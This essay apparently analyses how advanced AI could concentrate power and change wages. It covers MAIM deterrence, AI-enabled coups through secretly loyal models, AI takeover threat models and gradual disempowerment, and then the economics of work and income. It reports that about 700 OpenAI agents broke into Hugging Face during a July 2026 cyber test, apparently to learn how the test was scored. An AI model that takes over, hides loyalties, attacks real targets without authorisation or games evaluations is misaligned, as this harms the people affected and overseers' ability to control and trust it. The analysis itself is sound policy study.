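The threat works only if a state can tell when a rival is about to cross the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. Satellites can detect a missile test but not an improvement in an algorithm. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, says the proposal rests on the assumption that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans.

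Supporters of MAIM would put the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research by people with AI's help. Anthropic's experience suggests that this line would be hard to see. By the company's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, and a rise to 50% or 100% might not be visible from outside. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this with much less information than METR had. It might set the line too early and attack a project that posed no threat, or wait until it was too late to act.

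Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with much less clarity about the rules of engagement. MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps repeatedly, over something it suspects, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers still know how they built it.

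Deterrence could also become less stable as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* points out that developers might use AI to protect their projects from cyberattack and sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, so a state would have to choose between accepting its rival's dominance and starting a war, possibly with a nuclear power.

The proposal is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace. But even an unreliable threat of sabotage makes it less likely that whoever is ahead could quietly turn a six-month lead into dominance over other states.

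### A small group with obedient AI

A group that wanted to control only its own country would need a much smaller advantage. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their work would remove that protection.

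Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a short lead could become lasting power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would persist as the government and armed forces adopted them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, run cyber operations and design weapons.

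Slow adoption protects against the first two, because AI can't replace soldiers that an army still uses. It protects less against the third, since a group with exclusive access could begin with work that requires only computers. The group would still need a way to turn a plan into physical control, and a sitting head of state is much better placed to do that than a company executive. In his recent warning that a government could fall within months, Christiano assumes AI far more capable than any publicly known.

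The proposed safeguards follow from the three routes. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. They can also keep records of how their own leaders use these systems. A government could refuse to deploy military AI that obeys one person.

These safeguards need inspectors who don't depend on the company. According to Mother Jones, someone who co-wrote METR's report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR says anyone in that position would now have to withdraw from the work. METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

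People who used AI to seize power might not keep it. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it during the coup. If the AI's real aims differed from theirs, this would be its best opportunity to act on them. The same reader notes that if the AI handed power back to them, that would be evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it obedient.

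### Power that passes to AI systems

AI systems could also take power without any human plot. Cotra fears that the AI produced by a self-sustaining research loop could develop new weapons quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as Mother Jones quotes her. To take power this way, an AI would need both the ability and an aim that conflicts with people's interests.

In the discussion of KatjaGrace's summary, Kokotajlo suggests that such a takeover could look like a war between human factions rather than between people and machines, with an AI advising one side and ending up in charge. His model is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Other readers objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and that European diseases had killed much of the opposition. The alliances support Kokotajlo's point,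 since the allies expected to benefit from a power that later ruled them. But the diseases are a good reason not to treat the conquest as evidence of what superior technology can do by itself.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that requires no hostile AI and no leader. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to listen to the public. Companies need employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if elections and property laws stay the same.

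Each change can encourage the next. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for managers to decide. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to pass laws that suit them. People who get their news and advice from AI may come to accept these changes. Each choice can make sense for whoever makes it, so all of this can happen without anyone wanting the outcome.

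Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adapt by moving into jobs that specify what AI should do and check that it does it. They think poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable, and they list ways to control it without approving every action, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns. But they accept that when people must approve each decision, they tend either to approve without proper checking or to lose to a less safe competitor. Kulveit argues that the same competition would weaken the other controls.

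The gradual version is harder to rule out than the sudden one because it doesn't depend on AI advancing faster than rivals can copy it. It could happen even with ten equally good developers in five countries. But it also requires wide adoption, which usually takes decades, so it is much more likely to have begun by 2028 than to be complete.

### Cyber operations as a test

Cyber operations are an early test of how quickly a lead in AI becomes power. An attacker doesn't need a factory, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker also doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

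AI models already have substantial hacking ability. AISI uses simulated attacks on company networks to test whether a model can get from one computer to the next without help, but a real network may have staff who notice the intrusion and stop it.

Developers have responded by restricting their strongest models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The aim is to use the developer's lead to give defenders a head start. That head start might last roughly four to seven months, the lag AISI found for a leading open-weight model.

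A few months' head start is enough for some defenders and too short for others. Suppose a software company uses the restricted model to find and repair a flaw within a month, and half of the remaining users install the repair every two months. After a seven-month head start, an eighth of users are still exposed. If hospitals are slower, with half of those remaining installing it every six months, half of them are still exposed. With a four-month head start, about 35% of users and 71% of hospitals would be exposed. The repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

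Kapoor and Narayanan think that giving defenders access to AI tools matters more than keeping those tools from attackers. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search for security flaws on a scale no person could match. These became mainly defensive tools, because the people who run a system can examine it more thoroughly than an outsider can. But during that transition, in the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time, and want governments to pay to defend them.

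It is hard to tell who has gained more from early access so far, because nobody can count the attacks prevented by fixing a flaw, and victims and attackers may both keep successful attacks secret. Large software companies have probably benefited most, since they could use the new models first and have the staff to act on the results.

In the best-known attack of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a July test of their cyber abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test would be scored. The agents weren't seeking power, but they used a dangerous ability on a real target without authorisation. Restricting customers' access does not protect against what a model does inside the company that built it.

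A cyber advantage also tends to shrink once its holder uses it openly, because victims disconnect their systems and repair the flaws. An attacker could control a rival's computers for a week and still be far from controlling the rival. Secret attacks on other AI developers could have a more lasting effect. A leader could steal their methods or sabotage their training runs, and the developers might mistake the damage for ordinary engineering problems.

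## Which workers, firms and owners would gain

Expert-level AI would change what people earn even if nobody used it to seize power. The first experiments on who gains used models far weaker than those of late 2026 and tested them as aids to people who stayed in charge of the work. These experiments are mainly of historical interest, but they show how AI can narrow the gap between workers in one job and widen it in another.

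### When AI only assists

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large American software company. The company introduced an AI tool in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The tool, built on GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore.

Agents using the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

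The likely explanation is that the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones and kept some of their gains during tool outages, so they had learned something. The best agents also followed the tool's suggestions more over time, although this made their work slightly worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from.

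Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in writing. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on the second task. It cut their time by 40% and raised the quality of their work, as judged by people in the same occupations, by 18%. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT but only 0.14 with it, because the people who had done badly on the first task improved most.

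An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 322 small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult on WhatsApp, and compared them with 318 owners who did not get it. The experiment ran from May to November 2023 and found no significant average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss, because chance alone would produce a difference as large as that gain about 7% of the time if the adviser had no effect.

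Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Otis and colleagues give the examples of cutting prices, which is generic and can lose money, and renting out new gaming accessories, which suits a particular business and can make money. Unlike a support agent, who gets a suggested answer to one customer's question, a business owner gets a list of ideas and has to know which ones to ignore, so AI advice is more useful to an owner with better judgement.

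Newer trials don't settle which pattern is more common. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved conversations with customers but didn't resolve their problems any better, and that it disrupted top performers' work. In the biology trial with mid-2025 models, AI did not detectably help beginners complete the main laboratory sequence. The experienced developers METR studied were slower with early-2025 AI tools and possibly faster with later ones. The main evidence on 2026 models comes from polls such as Anthropic's, and the published averages don't compare stronger staff with weaker ones.

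### When AI replaces the expert

Noy and Zhang's experiment also included an early case of AI replacing human work. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unedited, and most of the others made only superficial changes. Those who used ChatGPT earned no higher grades on average than its raw output. The gap between strong and weak writers shrank largely because both were handing in ChatGPT's work. An employer who noticed this would have little reason to pay the better writer more, or perhaps to employ either for such tasks.

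Once AI can do the work alone, its price limits what an expert can charge. Suppose a tax lawyer charges $300 an hour, and AI can do an hour of her work equally well with $20 of computing. A client who cares only about the result won't pay her more than $20. If the client must also pay somebody $60 to check the AI's answer, the lawyer can charge up to $80. If software efficiency triples in a year and chips cost the same, the computing cost falls from $20 to about $7.

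A tax lawyer's pay can rise if AI does most of her job but she is still needed for the rest. Suppose each case takes her ten hours, for which she charges $3,000. AI learns to do nine hours of that work for a total of $180, but a lawyer must still spend the last hour negotiating with the tax authority. Lawyers can now handle ten times as many cases in the same time, so their pay depends on how far the price must fall to attract that many clients.

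| Extra cases for each 1% cut in price | Price at which every lawyer stays busy | Lawyer's pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $949 | $769 |
| 1.5% | $646 | $466 |
| 1% | $300 | $120 |

In this example, lawyers' earnings rise only if each 1% cut in price brings in about 1.3% more cases. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could grow massively if programming became cheaper, but they are less sure about advertising. The same AI could therefore raise programmers' pay while lowering copywriters' pay.

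The lawyer's higher pay lasts only until AI learns to negotiate. After that, $20 of computing could do an hour of her work, and if her pay fell from $769 an hour to match, she would lose about 97% of it. High pay for the last human tasks is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe. A student who chose a long training for that pay could finish just as it collapsed.

### Wages if AI can do every task

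*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. It divides human work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines become able to do more complex tasks over time. Each task is equally productive whether a person or a machine does it, and the economy needs all of them, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another.

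Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, chips and buildings) and L the amount of labour. Labour is scarce, and wages are higher than the return on capital, as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

People then do only the tasks that machines can't. If Φ rises too far, there are too few of those tasks to occupy everyone, and some people have to compete with machines for other tasks. Wages then fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

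Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. Labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. By their formulas, wages would then be about 64% below their starting level. More capital raises the 82% threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

| Scenario | Spread of automation | Wages |
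|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Grow with output, at roughly 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain for people indefinitely | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

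The burst-of-automation scenario may most closely resemble a world where AI masters desk work before robots can do physical work. Wages recover in it because investment eventually provides enough capital to make people scarce again in the tasks that only they can do. The recovery takes nine years, which is a long time for a family to wait, and that figure depends on the model's assumptions about saving.

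The basic model has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it is richer even when its wages collapse. In reality, many people own little besides their ability to work. Korinek and Suh also consider a case where workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. In that case, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while automation sharply devalues the labor of most others. They find that a fixed supply of a resource such as land or minerals lowers wages, but that AI that speeds up technological progress can raise them.

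*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about total wages. It assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually takes over all the "bottleneck" work that continued economic growth requires, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts. For either kind of work, a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

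Wages stay above zero because the work people do frees computing power for other uses. But output grows with computing power while wages stop growing, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Most income goes to people who own computing power. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource like land.

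He also argues that workers as a group cannot end up with less than they earned before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn the same wages. The argument fails if AI companies can outbid the zone for land or energy it needs. It also applies only to workers' combined earnings, so an expert's pay could still fall a long way.

Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no computing power, but computers already help to raise today's wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is the same as in an economy where machines can do nothing. The two papers are therefore closer than they look, because both allow wages to fall far below today's level without falling below the level in a world without machines.

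How soon AI limits wages depends on how much computing it needs. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in early 2023. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, those computers could have replaced only 1,000 to 100,000 people, too few to affect most wages. Today's models need much less for some work, since OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in a single cyber test in July 2026. But a shortage of chips would still protect workers for a while. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, say Restrepo's predictions describe a world with both AGI and abundant computing.

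If chips are the main limit, Restrepo expects change to be gradual enough for workers to move between tasks. If computing is plentiful and the limit is what AI knows how to do, pay can drop suddenly when AI learns a new task. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, as the tax lawyer does.

### What has happened to jobs

None of these models' predictions has come true so far. In their August update on young American workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job loss, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

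One would expect a shortfall among beginners if AI does the simple tasks that companies used to give new staff. A company can stop hiring without dismissing anybody, so the effect would show up among young people first. In the customer-support study, by contrast, the newest agents gained most from AI. Both findings could be true, since a tool that makes each beginner more productive may also let the company employ fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in that study that companies might respond by hiring more beginners or by developing AI that replaces workers, but they had no data on wages or on the company's overall demand for workers.

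Remote work could also explain the gap. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly done on computers, so they are the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less training. The gap would then have appeared even without AI. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare occupations that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

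Wu's finding of no spike in graduate unemployment can be consistent with the 19% gap, because people who can't get one job often take another or go back to university. If the exposed occupations employed a fifth of young workers, a 19% shortfall would affect about 4% of all young workers. If three quarters of those found other work, unemployment among young workers would rise by only about one percentage point, which could easily be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the job market. The shortfall would still matter to a graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop.

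### More code, but few new products

Companies' own results are also modest. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A large speedup in coding could lead to a much smaller increase in releases. If coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and programmers do it 2.8 times as fast, the whole release takes 23% less time, so the company can produce 30% more releases. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, which faster coding doesn't shorten. AI that could also do those things would have a much larger effect, so the 30% is a poor guide to what expert-level AI would do.

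A separate problem is that downloads did not increase. Users have limited time, so new programs may mostly take users from old ones, which can benefit a company without benefiting its industry.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need several years to reorganise their work before AI raises their profits, and some probably bought AI without a good use for it. One would also expect flat profits if AI works but competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers.

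### Who keeps the money

Chip makers have gained most so far, judging by revenue. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $385 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year in July. So AI developers' customers were paying for only part of the chips, and investors and the technology companies' other businesses were paying for much of the rest.

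AI developers' revenue isn't all profit, because they pay much of it to the companies that supply their computing power. Revenue growth could also slow. Todd had forecast that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may be his one forecast that was too optimistic.

Chip makers may not keep their advantage either. Korinek and Suh expect computing equipment to earn very high returns at first, but only ordinary returns once there is enough of it, which they say could take a long time. Nvidia's customers and rivals have a strong incentive to design their own chips, though Huawei's difficulties show how hard it is to make good ones in large numbers.

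Competition limits AI developers' profits more quickly. Suppose the best model saves a customer $100 on a piece of work, and a rival's slightly weaker model saves $90. Each costs $5 to run, and the rival charges only that. The customer keeps $85 by using the rival, so the leader can charge at most $15, for a profit of at most $10. Without a rival, it could charge almost $100. A developer's profit therefore depends on how much more its model saves customers than a rival's does, rather than on the total savings.

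The best open-weight models are only about six or seven months behind the best closed ones, and any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. A developer that wants to charge a high price therefore has to keep releasing better models. Kimi K3 already costs less than Claude Opus 4.8.

Buyers of AI work can gain a great deal. In Epoch's test, Claude Opus 4.7 did 2 to 17 weeks of an engineer's work for $251. If an engineer costs $3,000 a week, the same work would have cost $6,000 to $51,000, so the AI's price was about 0.5% to 4% of the engineer's. These figures come from one successful job rather than an average. The gain would also be smaller if someone had to spend days checking the result.

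Companies that use AI also face pressure to lower their prices. The first law firm to automate its research can charge the old fee and keep the savings. Once every firm has done it, clients can demand a lower fee. A firm keeps more of the gain if it has something rivals can't easily copy, such as a patent, a trusted name or years of customer data.

The final customer may get most of the benefit, but many customers are also workers. If tax advice falls from $3,000 to $300 a case, a shopkeeper saves $2,700 and the tax lawyer may lose more than half her income. The lawyer also pays less for her doctor and architect. Whether she is better off depends on how much of her income came from selling expertise and how much she spends on other people's. Cheaper advice helps less with rent, because AI doesn't add land in city centers.

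Competition also does not prevent the outcome Restrepo describes. It removes the extra profit a company earns by being ahead of its rivals, but the owner of a scarce chip still earns whatever the chip can produce. In his model, every market is perfectly competitive and nearly all income still goes to the owners of computing power. People who want a share of that income without relying on the government have to own some computing power. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, but someone with no savings can't buy them.

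### From ability to job loss

Even after AI can do a job, replacing the person who has it takes time. A company has to discover that the AI is good enough, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In many professions, the law also requires a licensed person to sign documents. Only 5.7% of work tasks involved AI at the end of 2025, and Todd had forecast 12% by 2027.

Physical work will take longer to automate. Anthropic's Tao Lin told Palisade that companies must first develop better robots and then manufacture billions of them, according to The Free Press Journal. If factories built 10 million suitable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would build the billionth in the seventh year. Lin expects nearly everyone to lose their job and change occupations before permanent unemployment becomes common. Electricians and nurses might then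 have to compete with former accountants long before they compete with robots, which could lower their wages.

The delays will be shorter for some workers than others. A freelance translator has no contract that protects her next assignment, and her clients can try an AI model immediately. A hospital doctor's work may be no harder for AI, but the doctor has a licence, an employer that changes slowly and patients who may insist on seeing a person.

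Some jobs may stay human because people want them to. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. MIT News quotes Zhang as saying that the right policy would be very different depending on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or high earners.

Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, this can raise wages considerably because investment has more time to keep up, but the economy loses more output every year. A country that protected wages this way would also give up income it could have taxed to support people who lose their jobs.
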